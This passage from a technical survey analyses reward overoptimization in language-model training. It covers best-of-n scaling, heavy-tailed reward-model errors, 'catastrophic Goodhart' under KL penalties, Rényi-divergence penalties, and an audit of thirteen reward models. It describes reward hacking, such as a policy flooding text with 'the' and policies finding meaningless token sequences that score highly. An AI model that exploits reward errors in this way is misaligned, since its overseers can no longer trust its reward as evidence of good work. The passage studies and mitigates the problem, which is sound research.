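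For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks across ten values of M, compared with 80.3 per cent for a line in √M and 57.1 per cent for a line in M. The gain therefore grows very slowly with the amount of data. The results were similar when the policy weighted responses by an exponential function of their proxy reward, and when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

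For the smallest proxy, a line in log M explained 99.0 per cent of the variance, and a statistical test could not distinguish this fit from one in √(log M). With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, the tests favoured √(log M). The two curves are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles over the range tested, from 6.4 to 12.6. If they agree at both ends, they differ in between by at most about 4 per cent of the total rise.

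A good fit is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. In the experiment, each response appeared in only one comparison. If rewards were independent, the only information about a response would be whether it won or lost its pair. The average winner is only 0.56σ better than the average response, so the gain could not exceed 0.56σ at any M. The proxies also had to score new responses to new prompts, and with independent rewards, comparisons give no information about responses they don't include. The growth with M must therefore come mostly from generalization between similar responses, which the model represents only crudely through p. M was increased by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, so the experiment does not separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

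### Does the theory predict a decline?

The theory explains why gold reward stops rising, but not why it falls. In the construction by Aouad and colleagues, the proxy reward of each response is its posterior mean given all the comparisons. As in the earlier Bayesian argument, there is no overestimate, whichever response the policy chooses. Allowing more divergence therefore never lowers the proxy reward or the gold reward. Aouad and colleagues warn that a faster increase in K risks overoptimization, but in their model the extra divergence leaves the gold reward unchanged rather than reducing it.

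The average gold reward from best-of-n can fall as n grows if the proxy is not a posterior mean. Suppose 99 per cent of responses are ordinary and have a proxy reward equal to their gold reward, which has a standard deviation of 1. The other 1 per cent are unfamiliar, with a gold reward of 0 and a random proxy reward with a standard deviation of 2. The average gold reward reaches about 2.3 at n = 200, then falls to about 2.0 at n = 1,000 and 0.3 at n = 10,000, because the selected response is increasingly often an unfamiliar one. A posterior mean would score every unfamiliar response 0, and the average gold reward would rise to about 3.85 at n = 10,000.

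Mroueh derives a penalty that could produce a decline, but only by assuming that the proxy's overestimation grows at least in proportion to a KL divergence. The gain in gold reward is then at most a multiple of √KL minus a multiple of KL. This bound resembles Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, d × (α − βd), although the KL divergence in the penalty is that of a policy optimized for the gold reward. The derivation does not explain why overestimation should grow this way, so β still has to be measured.

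### When unexplored outcomes are worse than the starting point

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a similar model in which too much optimization does cause harm. An agent knows its environment and picks the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward. The true rewards of different outcomes are independent, as in the model of Aouad and colleagues, but most outcomes are much worse than the result of acting at random. For example, an untrained robot falls over and does little damage, while a very capable robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world in ways that almost nobody wants.

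This assumption explains why the two theories differ. Aouad and colleagues assume that a response nobody has compared is as good on average as the base policy's responses, so choosing one does no harm on average. Marklund and colleagues assume that an arbitrary outcome is much worse than the starting point, and in their theory a capable agent with too little information about the true rewards therefore does worse than one that acts at random.

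They prove a lower bound on the information that a safe proxy must contain:

information ≥ (1/a) × D.

Each outcome has some probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and a is the highest of these probabilities. D is a KL divergence that compares the required value with the value of optimizing an arbitrary reward. The factor 1/a arises because the designer does not know which outcomes will be attainable. The agent goes down the proxy's ranking until it reaches an outcome it can attain, which takes about 1/a steps, so the proxy must rank about that many safe outcomes near the top. If a is one in a million, the required value is 0.5 and an arbitrary reward yields 0.001, the proxy needs about 4 million bits. A comparison between two responses supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons.

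The figure depends heavily on how well the proxy generalizes. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal rewards, and argue that generalization helps little because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If each group instead contained 1,000 outcomes that were attainable independently of one another, the chance of attaining at least one of them would be about one in a thousand, and the requirement would fall from 4 million bits to about 4,000. Whether the theorem implies an impractical amount of data therefore depends on how independently similar outcomes can be attained in real environments, which nobody has measured.

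They also prove that limited optimization can help, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. If some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, then for any positive amount of information, some proxy and some strength of KL penalty let the agent improve on its starting point. This is an existence result, so it does not specify how strong the penalty should be or guarantee that a given proxy is suitable.

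*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, measures harm against what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than that baseline, but the researchers would not call this a catastrophe. They therefore compare the agent's loss from the baseline with the loss from a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as one in which every state of the world is equally likely. The closer the agent's loss comes to that second loss, the more it has undone of what people have built.

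## Reward errors with wide or heavy tails

The overestimate depends on the distribution of the errors as well as the number of trials. Most calculations so far used the normal distribution, for which the exact number hardly matters. Distributions with other tails give very different overestimates for the same number of trials. The table shows the expected maximum of n independent errors from five distributions, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

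| Distribution of the errors | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Normal | 3.24 | 4.86 |
| Exponential | 6.49 | 13.4 |
| Square of an exponential | 12.4 | 46.2 |
| Power law (chance of exceeding x proportional to 1/x³) | 13.9 | 155 |

(The unshifted exponential distribution has a mean of 1, and the highest of 1,000 draws from it averages 7.49.)

An effective number of trials can't correct for an unknown tail. The highest of 1,000 exponential errors is about as large as the highest of 10¹⁰ normal ones, but matching the highest of a million exponential errors takes about 10⁴⁰ normal ones. Adding draws also raises the maximum more when the tail is heavier. Ten times as many draws add about 0.6 standard deviations to the maximum of 1,000 normal errors and 2.3 to that of 1,000 exponential errors, and they more than double the maximum under the power law.

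Global p-values also depend on the tail of the error distribution, because local p-values do. For independent tests, the trials factor is the same function of the local p-value for every distribution. An error at least 5 standard deviations above the mean has a probability of 0.00000029 under a normal distribution and 0.0025 under an exponential one. The chance of at least one such error in 1,000 independent draws is 0.03 per cent for the normal and 92 per cent for the exponential.

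### Three laws for the maximum

Extreme-value theory describes how the maximum of n independent draws behaves as n grows. If the maximum settles into a fixed distribution after shifting and rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett published this theorem in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko completed it in 1943.

| Law | Example of a single draw | Rescaled maximum | Limiting chance that it is at most z |
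|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Exponential with mean 1 | maximum − ln n | exp(−e^(−z)) |
| Fréchet | Power law, exceeding x with chance 1/x^a | maximum / n^(1/a) | exp(−z^(−a)), for z > 0 |
| Weibull | Uniform between 0 and 1 | n × (maximum − 1) | e^z, for z ≤ 0 |

All three examples follow from the limit (1 − x/n)^n → e^(−x). An exponential draw exceeds ln n + z with probability e^(−z)/n. All n draws therefore stay below that level with probability (1 − e^(−z)/n)^n, which approaches exp(−e^(−z)), the Gumbel law.

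Knowing which law applies is not enough to calculate the overestimate. The Gumbel law covers the normal, the exponential and the square of an exponential, yet their expected maxima at n = 1,000 range from 3.24 to 12.4. They differ because the maximum must be shifted and rescaled to fit the law, by amounts that depend on the tail of a single draw's distribution.

### A contest between correct and incorrect answers

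Errors can also mislead a policy just by being more widely spread for bad answers than for good ones. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) study questions whose answers are either right or wrong, such as mathematics problems. If a fraction p of the base policy's answers are correct, n draws contain about np correct answers and n(1 − p) incorrect answers. Best-of-n succeeds if the best-scoring correct answer scores higher than the best-scoring incorrect one.

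Suppose that the scores of correct answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of incorrect answers are normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest score in each group is then roughly its mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. When n is small, the means decide the contest. When n is large, the standard deviations do, so if incorrect answers have the wider spread, they eventually win even with a lower mean. The two maxima are level when

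μ_c + σ_c × √(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w × √(2 ln n).

Solving for n gives the crossover,

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

With a mean difference of 1 and σ_c = 1, the crossover is about 7 for σ_w = 1.5, 259 for σ_w = 1.3 and 270,000 for σ_w = 1.2. A developer would therefore need to know both spreads very precisely to predict the crossover.

Accuracy can follow four patterns as n grows:

| | Correct answers have the wider spread | Incorrect answers have the wider spread |
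|---|---|---|
| Correct answers have the higher mean | Rises throughout | Rises, then falls |
| Incorrect answers have the higher mean | Falls, then rises | Falls throughout |

Even where accuracy approaches 100 per cent, it does so slowly. With a perfect checker, best-of-n fails only if all n answers are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)^n, where p is the probability that a single answer is correct. If a reward model instead gives correct and incorrect answers the same mean reward, but the rewards for correct answers have a spread 1.2 times as wide, the failure rate falls roughly as n^(−0.44), so ten times as many answers reduce it by a factor of less than three.

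Yano and colleagues found that n* agreed well with the best n in simulations with normal scores, but they describe it as an approximate scale, not the exact optimum. The two can differ greatly. Because best-of-n selects by score alone, the chance that the winner is correct equals the share of correct answers among all answers with the winner's score. Averaging this share over the possible winning scores gives the accuracy at any n. The table shows this accuracy for a mean difference of 1, σ_c = 1 and a base policy that is right half the time.

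| σ_w | Crossover n* | Best n | Accuracy at the best n | Accuracy at n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | about 5 | 65% | 65% |
| 1.3 | 259 | about 14 | 71% | 64% |
| 1.2 | 270,000 | about 100 | 78% | 62% |

Accuracy peaks at a smaller n than the one at which the two groups' maxima are equal. When the maxima are equal, each group supplies the highest-scoring answer about equally often, so accuracy has already fallen back towards 50 per cent. For σ_w = 1.2, an answer is most likely to be correct if it scores 3.27 above the incorrect mean, and above that point a higher score makes it less likely to be correct. A developer who knew both distributions could rank answers by their chance of being correct instead of by raw score, and accuracy would then never fall as n increased.

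### Stopping the search early

Yano and colleagues turn the crossover into a rule for stopping the search, which needs no information about which answers are correct:

1. Draw at least 32 answers and score them.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores, and treat the one with the higher mean as the correct answers.
3. If the other distribution has the wider spread, estimate n* from the fitted values.
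4. Stop once the number of answers reaches n*. Otherwise draw another answer and repeat.

The rule was tested on a public dataset with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Six reward models scored the answers. In a summary of 18 combinations of reward model, benchmark and language model, correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18, and incorrect answers had the larger score variance in 16.

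The table shows accuracy at a budget of 8,192 answers for four of the reward models. The "declining cases" are those in which best-of-n became less accurate as n grew.

| Reward model | All cases: full search / early stopping | Declining cases: full search / early stopping | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% / 37.3% | 3.7% / 7.9% | 27.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 37.5% / 37.6% | 17.9% / 20.0% | 21.0% |
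| Skywork-Qwen3-8B | 39.5% / 39.4% | 4.9% / 8.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-RM-RB2 | 34.3% / 35.0% | 5.7% / 11.6% | 32.0% |

The rule mainly saves computation. In the declining cases, accuracy at 32 answers was between 16 and 25 per cent, and early stopping recovered only 29 to 44 per cent of the later loss. One likely reason is that n* tends to be larger than the best n.

Overall accuracy kept rising with n for all four models, although the conditions for an eventual decline held in 71 per cent of the individual cases. In many of these cases, the crossover may lie beyond 8,192 answers. The normal model also exaggerates the danger when the extra variance comes from very low scores, because answers with such scores are never selected. The scores of incorrect answers were skewed towards low values in 12 of the 18 combinations. On one set of mathematics answers, the incorrect answers' scores passed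 a normality test for only 9 to 45 per cent of problems, depending on which of the four Skywork reward models scored them.

The rule can also misclassify incorrect answers as correct. Incorrect answers had the higher mean in 11 per cent of cases, but stopping early could do harm in only 1.4 per cent, where accuracy would have fallen and then recovered. Requiring a gap of at least 1 between the fitted means would reduce that 1.4 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

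### Unlimited reward at almost no KL cost

The earlier KL bound on the overestimate, τ√(2 × KL), assumes that the errors have light tails. Its proof uses the average of e^(t × error) over the base policy's responses, which is infinite for every t > 0 if the errors are heavy-tailed. Formally, an error is heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) × (chance that the error exceeds x)

grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0.

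Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL limit then gives no protection at all. They start from the base policy and raise the total probability of responses with errors above x to c/x, where c is any constant. They scale down the other responses slightly to compensate. The average error rises by at least about c, since a fraction c/x of the responses now have errors of x or more. The KL cost is at most about

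(c/x) × ln(1 / chance that the error exceeds x).

With heavy-tailed errors, the logarithm grows more slowly than x, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as x increases. Since c can be arbitrarily large, the policy can obtain any average proxy reward within any KL limit.

The table gives the KL divergence for c = 10. The average error rises by 15 for the power law and by 10 in the other cases.

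| Distribution of the errors | 1% of responses have errors above 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 has an error above 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 5,000 nats | 5,000,000 nats |
| Exponential | 9.9 nats | 10 nats |
| Power law (1/x³) | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |

Under the power law, the policy in the last column behaves like the base policy 99,999 times in 100,000. If the gold reward has a light tail, the KL bound applies to it, so its average under this policy can't be much higher than under the base policy. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the proxy reward grows without limit while the gold reward does not increase.

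Such a policy would be hard to recognize from a sample of its responses. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post about the same result, objects that training would normally have to try the extreme responses first, and that their rewards would stand out. The objection is a good one when applied to current training methods, provided someone looks at the outliers. The reply is that future systems might find extreme actions without trying them during training.

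The theorem proves that these policies exist, but not that training will find them. To test this, Kwa and colleagues trained a language model with 1 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. They used an ordinary reward model as the gold reward and added a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to make the proxy reward. The training program adjusted its KL penalty to hold the divergence near a target. The policy first wrote reasonable text with a few extra uses of "the", then text full of them, and its proxy reward passed one billion. They point out that capping the reward would have prevented this. A cap has a drawback when real outcomes are heavy-tailed, because a trading system with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap.

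### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the gold reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the gold reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the gold reward without limit. They obtain similar results, under slightly stronger conditions on the tails, for a policy that picks at random among responses above a proxy-reward threshold. As the threshold rises, the average gold reward grows without limit if the error's tail is light enough, but returns to the base policy's average if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the gold reward's. *Whether or Where?* (2026) similarly uses error tails to classify the limits of best-of-n.

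Independence is essential. In one of their examples, the gold reward is standard normal. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when the gold reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of gold reward, yet the highest proxy rewards come almost entirely from ordinary responses, because only they have errors. Responses with a proxy reward of 2 have an average gold reward of 0.87, and those with a proxy reward of 4 average only 0.29. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit at very high thresholds as 0. It is actually 1, because within the ordinary range a better response still needs less error to pass the threshold. In either case the gold reward stops growing.)

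The damage comes from errors that are wider for worse responses, as with the incorrect answers in the contest. Gold reward fell in the 2022 measurements, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in the reward models used there depended on response quality, since the open reward models they examined appeared to have light tails.

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, one based on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling with 7 billion. Each scored 30,000 random sequences of tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores were approximately normal, except for Starling's scores of random sequences, which were ambiguous. They then used an optimization algorithm to search for sequences that Starling overrated. The best had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model, and its probability under that model was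 about e^(−1,340). A policy that wrote this sequence 1 per cent of the time would gain only about 0.02 in proxy reward, while its KL divergence from the chat model would increase by 13 nats.

This evidence covers proxy rewards rather than reward errors, although a heavy-tailed error would normally make the proxy reward heavy-tailed too. It also provides little information about rare failures. If one response in 100,000 had an enormous error, a sample of 16,000 would miss it about 85 per cent of the time, while a policy trained on millions of responses could find that response and learn to repeat it. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their search covered only a small part of the possible sequences.

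### Why best-of-n is safer

Best-of-n is less exposed to catastrophic Goodhart because it can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of n. In the power-law example, the base policy produces an error above 1,000 with probability one in a billion. A policy with a KL limit of 0.15 nats can raise that probability to 1 per cent, a factor of 10 million. Best-of-1,000 has a much larger KL divergence, 5.9 nats, but can raise the probability to at most one in a million. The forum post likewise recommends capping the probability ratio of every action when errors are heavy-tailed.

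The cap limits the size of the overestimate, but the gold reward can still decline. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws. The gold reward had a standard deviation of 2 and the independent error had one of 1, except for one error distribution with infinite variance. With normal errors, the gold reward rose throughout. With heavy-tailed errors of finite variance, it usually began to fall between 100 and 1,000 draws, even though most of the variation in proxy reward came from the gold reward. With infinite-variance errors, the search never noticeably raised the gold reward.

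### Limiting Rényi divergence

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with a measure that gives more weight to large probability ratios. They consider errors for which

chance that |error| is at least x ≤ 2 × exp(−(x/K)^θ),

where K sets the scale and θ describes the tail. Normal errors have θ = 2, exponential errors have θ = 1, and values below 1 allow heavy tails. The square of an exponential has θ = 1/2. They prove that the expected maximum of n such errors grows no faster than

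(ln n)^(1/θ),

and that some errors do grow this fast. For θ = 2 this is the familiar square root of ln n. For θ = 1/2 it is the square of ln n, so going from 1,000 draws to a million roughly quadruples the maximum, as in the first table. Power laws have heavier tails than any θ allows, so the bound doesn't cover them.

Zhang and colleagues also show that the mutual information in Russo and Zou's bound can stay small while the bias grows without limit. Suppose an analyst reports the highest of n results with probability 1/ln n and a random one otherwise. If the results are squares of exponential random variables, increasing n from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises the mutual information only from 0.59 to 0.74 nats, and it never exceeds 1 nat for any n. The bias rises from 1.8 to 3.3 standard deviations and keeps growing with n. The bound for normal tails would limit the bias to 1.1 standard deviations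 at the smaller n and 1.2 at the larger.

Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

(1/(α − 1)) × ln(average of ratio^α),

where the ratio is the same probability ratio as in the KL divergence, but the average is over the base policy's responses. As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. Raising the ratio to a power makes it expensive to favour a very rare response heavily. In the power-law example, the policy that gives 1 per cent of its probability to errors above 1,000 has a Rényi divergence of 11.5 nats at α = 2, against a KL divergence of 0.15. Moving to one response in 100,000 with an error above a million raises the Rényi divergence to 18.4 nats, although it lowers the KL divergence.

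If the errors satisfy the tail condition, the average gain in proxy reward is at most a constant times (Rényi divergence + another constant)^(1/θ), plus a further constant. A fixed limit on Rényi divergence therefore rules out unlimited proxy reward. The best policy under such a limit multiplies each response's base probability by a factor proportional to

(proxy reward − cutoff)^(1/(α − 1)),

and never writes responses below the cutoff. A KL penalty instead uses a factor that grows exponentially with the proxy reward, and with a heavy-tailed reward the resulting probabilities no longer have a finite total.

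At α = 2, the factor is the one Huang and colleagues use in inference-time pessimism, and the Rényi divergence is the logarithm of their average probability ratio C. Their bound of ε × √C on the average error therefore also applies to any errors with a finite mean square, even if they follow a power law.

### Experiments with Rényi penalties

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A small reward model supplied the proxy reward, and a stronger one supplied the gold reward. To produce heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each proxy reward to the power κ and kept its sign, with κ equal to 1, 6, 8 or 10. They trained policies for up to 1,500 steps with penalties of order 1 (KL) to 10, then evaluated the policies on 128 held-out prompts.

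With a KL penalty and κ above 1, the gold reward rose and then collapsed while the proxy reward generally kept rising. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and above, the gold reward typically rose and levelled off. The results were similar when the heavy tails came instead from random noise added to the rewards.

The power transformation makes the highest proxy reward far larger, but it would not have changed which response best-of-n selects for any κ, because it keeps all responses in the same order. A heavy-tailed proxy reward therefore does not by itself make best-of-n choose badly. Reinforcement learning is more vulnerable because it averages the scores, so a few extreme ones can dominate an update.

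In another experiment, the heavy tails came from weaknesses in the reward model. It received the policy's output as raw token IDs instead of text, which allowed the policy to find meaningless sequences with very high rewards. With a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, the scores from both reward models tended to rise together and level off.

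The Rényi penalty's advantage over KL may partly reflect its greater strength. Zhang and colleagues used a coefficient of 1 for every divergence, but a given policy's Rényi divergence is never smaller than its KL divergence and is often much larger. The Rényi policies may therefore have stopped before the gold reward would have fallen. A fairer comparison would tune the coefficient separately for each order and compare the highest gold reward reached with each penalty.

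## An audit of thirteen reward models

The location of the gold reward's peak is hard to predict from the error distribution, because it depends on tails that a developer can rarely measure. For best-of-n, *Whether or Where?* takes the more direct approach of ranking a policy's responses by proxy reward and measuring the gold reward of those near the top. This requires gold labels, but not an effective number of trials or the variance of the errors.

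### Averaging over the ranking

Let Q(u) be the average gold reward of responses at rank u, where the rank is again the fraction of the base policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower. The winner's rank has density n u^(n−1), as in the derivation of the KL formula, and winning carries no information about the gold reward beyond the rank itself. The expected gold reward of best-of-n is therefore

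V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n u^(n−1) du,

with u running from 0 to 1.

The number of trials in this formula is n. The reward model is fixed, so only the policy's responses are random, and best-of-n draws those independently. Q already includes any error that similar responses share.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues had used the same formula in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), with a simple example. Q(u) is proportional to u¹² × (1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1, so the gold reward rises until about the 92nd percentile of the ranking and then falls to 0 at the top. The average gold reward is 0.19 for a random response, 0.68 for the best of 12, 0.27 for the best of 100 and 0.03 for the best of 1,000.

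The formula contains only ranks, so proxy rewards affect V(n) only through the order in which they place the responses.

### When more search hurts

Drawing one more response changes the winner only if the new response ranks above the old winner. The expected gold reward then changes by the difference in Q between the two ranks. Averaging over all the possibilities gives

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ (1 − u) dQ(u),

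where dQ(u) is the change in Q at rank u. The factor uⁿ is the chance that the first n responses all rank below u, and 1 − u is the chance that the new one ranks above it. Neither factor is ever negative, so V can fall only if Q falls somewhere. V also can't have more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, a developer can stop at the first n for which another response no longer helps.

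The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the value of a further response depends mostly on Q near the top 1/n of the ranking. A defect at the very top therefore has almost no effect on small searches. If a reward model misjudges only the top 0.1 per cent of answers, the accuracy of best-of-10 can change by at most 1 percentage point, but that of best-of-1,000 can change by up to 63 points. The usual benchmarks for reward models average over ordinary responses, so they contain little information about the top of the ranking.

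### Three outcomes for independent errors

To study the top of the ranking, *Whether or Where?* models the proxy reward as a bounded gold reward plus an independent error. An extreme proxy reward could come from a good response with a large error or from a bad response with an even larger one. Which is more likely depends on how much rarer the larger error is.

Suppose that half of all answers are right, that right answers have a gold reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and that the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the chance that an answer with a given proxy reward is right.

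| Distribution of the errors | Proxy reward 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92% | 98.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace (exponential in both directions) | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom | 80% | 70% | 60% | 51% |

With normal errors, the larger error becomes increasingly rare relative to the smaller one, so Q approaches the highest possible gold reward. With Laplace errors, the ratio between the two probabilities is constant, and Q levels off above the average of all responses. The Student-t distribution has a power-law tail, in which an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of quality, and Q returns to the average of all responses. If a moderate search beats random choice, Q must therefore peak at some finite n. For the errors in the last row, this n is about 11.

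### Normal errors that are larger for bad responses

Normal errors are safe only if their size does not depend on quality. If a response with gold reward r has an error with standard deviation σ(r), the logarithm of the probability density of a proxy reward s is approximately

−s²/(2σ(r)²) + s × r/σ(r)².

For large s the first term dominates, and it depends on the gold reward only through σ(r). As with correct and incorrect answers, the highest scores therefore come from the responses with the largest errors, even if those responses are the worst.

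The researchers simulated this with gold rewards spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, so that a random choice averages 0. Errors on the worst responses had a standard deviation about seven times that of errors on the best. At the weakest of six correlations between proxy and gold reward, the average gold reward from best-of-n peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 1.94 at n = 512. Since the peak could not exceed 1.73, the final average was below that of random choice. At a correlation of 0.8, the proxy ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly, yet the gold reward still peaked at n = 32 and then fell by 0.60. At the two highest correlations, it did not fall within 512 draws, although in theory it eventually must.

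They also ran 162 simulations with other kinds of error, using three distributions of gold reward. For evenly spread gold rewards, normal errors never produced a decline and Laplace errors produced only plateaus. Student-t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom produced a decline at every correlation. Better proxies delayed the decline. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30.

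### One failure in mathematics

In a test on real reward models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 GSM8K questions. Four reward models scored each answer twice, once with the question and once without it. Only one of the 16 combinations of reward model, problem set and scoring method showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy. When Tulu-3 8B scored MATH-500 answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6.0 percentage points lower at n = 256 (95 per cent interval 3.2 to 8.8).

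Two further tests with Tulu suggest that the missing question is not the cause, even though a reward model can hardly check an answer without the problem.

| What Tulu received | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 256 | Top 1% of answers compared with all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 64 | 0.5 points (not significant) | +5.4 points |
| Answer alone | 4 | 6.0 points | −3.1 points |
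| "[Question omitted]" and answer | 96 | 0.8 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| Another problem's question and answer | 16 | 1.0 points (not significant) | +2.3 points |

The clear decline disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question, although Tulu still had no information about the problem. The answer-alone format had also presented the answer as the user's message instead of the assistant's reply, which may have caused the failure or contributed to it. A preference for long answers does not explain the failure, because the top-scoring answers in that format were shorter than the rest. They were also less likely to contain a clearly marked final answer.

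### Six failures in code

The largest test used a public dataset called PPE, in which four language models wrote a total of 32 responses to each prompt. It had about 500 prompts for each of five tasks: mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, Python programming and following instructions. Thirteen reward models scored the responses, which made 65 combinations of reward model and task. For each combination, the test compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses with the accuracy of all 32.

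The top four were less accurate than average in only six combinations, all of them in programming.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Top four compared with all 32 | Best n | Accuracy lost between the best n and n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points |
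| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus-7B showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. For the last four models in the table, the best n was 1, so choosing a program at random was better than any search. Correcting the winning score would not help with these models, because they tend to rank wrong programs above right ones. Size did not prevent this problem, since Nemotron has 340 billion parameters.

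The wrong programs near the top looked polished. They were about 13 per cent longer than other wrong programs and more likely to describe what the function does, but less likely to include examples or checks. These are only associations, and the six reward models all judged the same programs.

The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus's top four were 13.0 points more accurate than average for programs by Llama-3-8B, but 12.7 points less accurate for programs by Claude 3 Haiku. A safe n for one policy may therefore be unsafe for another. All the policies and reward models in PPE date from 2024 or earlier, so the share of failures may well differ today.

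### Capping the search

The researchers turned the comparison into a rule for choosing n:

1. Divide the prompts into two halves.
2. On the first half, compare the top four responses with all 32.
3. If the top four are less accurate, choose the n between 1 and 32 that gives the highest accuracy on that half. Otherwise keep n = 32.
4. Measure the accuracy of the chosen n on the second half, then swap the halves and repeat.

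Compared with always using best-of-32, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points across the 65 combinations. Almost all of this gain came from the six failures, where accuracy rose by an average of 9.2 points. Testing so many combinations can itself produce spurious gains, so the researchers controlled the false discovery rate, and four of the six gains remained significant.

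Soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n responses at random with probabilities that rise exponentially with rank, did about as well as the cap. With its strength tuned on the same halves, it gained 0.68 points overall and 9.2 points on the six failures. The cap, however, leaves the other combinations unchanged and uses fewer responses where it applies.

Ordinary rank accuracy (the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly) identified the cases where a cap helped almost as well as the top-four measure did. Of the 130 halves, nine had a cap that clearly improved accuracy on the other half. When one of these nine is compared with one of the other 121 at random, the top-four measure assigns the higher risk to the right one 98.3 per cent of the time. Rank accuracy does so 97.2 per cent of the time, and the difference is within the statistical error. In theory a reward model can rank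 most pairs correctly and still fail at the top, as in the simulation with 83 per cent rank accuracy. In PPE, the models that failed at the top were poor rankers in general, so a developer could have spotted them without the new measure. The audit does add an estimate of the n at which the harm begins.

### No guarantee beyond the pool

A ranked pool of K responses per prompt gives the expected best-of-n accuracy for every n up to K, because the response with the jth-lowest score wins a known fraction of best-of-n draws. It does not give the accuracy for larger n. *Whether or Where?* proves that, for any pool's results, another curve Q would give almost the same results up to K and then return to the average.

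Such a curve could easily arise in practice. Suppose a reward model's errors are normal except on one response in 100,000, where the error is heavy-tailed. This changes the accuracy of best-of-32 by at most 0.03 percentage points and that of best-of-256 by at most 0.26, which no realistic test would detect. But with enough draws, the winner will nearly always be a response with a heavy-tailed error, and accuracy will fall back to that of a random answer. Making these errors rarer only delays the decline. Adding more prompts makes the measured curve more precise but does not extend it to larger n, so the PPE results support no recommendation above n = 32.

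Similarly, in the simulations with Student-t errors (30 degrees of freedom), the gold reward was still rising at n = 512, although it must eventually return to the average.

### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues had proposed two tools for controlling the search. The first, Best-of-Poisson, makes the number of responses random. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, writes that many responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The winner's rank is at most u with probability u × e^(−μ(1−u)), and differentiating this gives the density

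(μu + 1) × e^(−μ(1−u)).

The density for Best-of-Poisson is very close to that of the best possible policy under a KL penalty when the reward is the rank itself. At the same average rank, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher. A developer can therefore approximate a range of such policies by changing μ, without any training. The method needs no gold labels to run, but it does not prevent overoptimization. In Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward rose and then fell as μ increased, much as it did with n.

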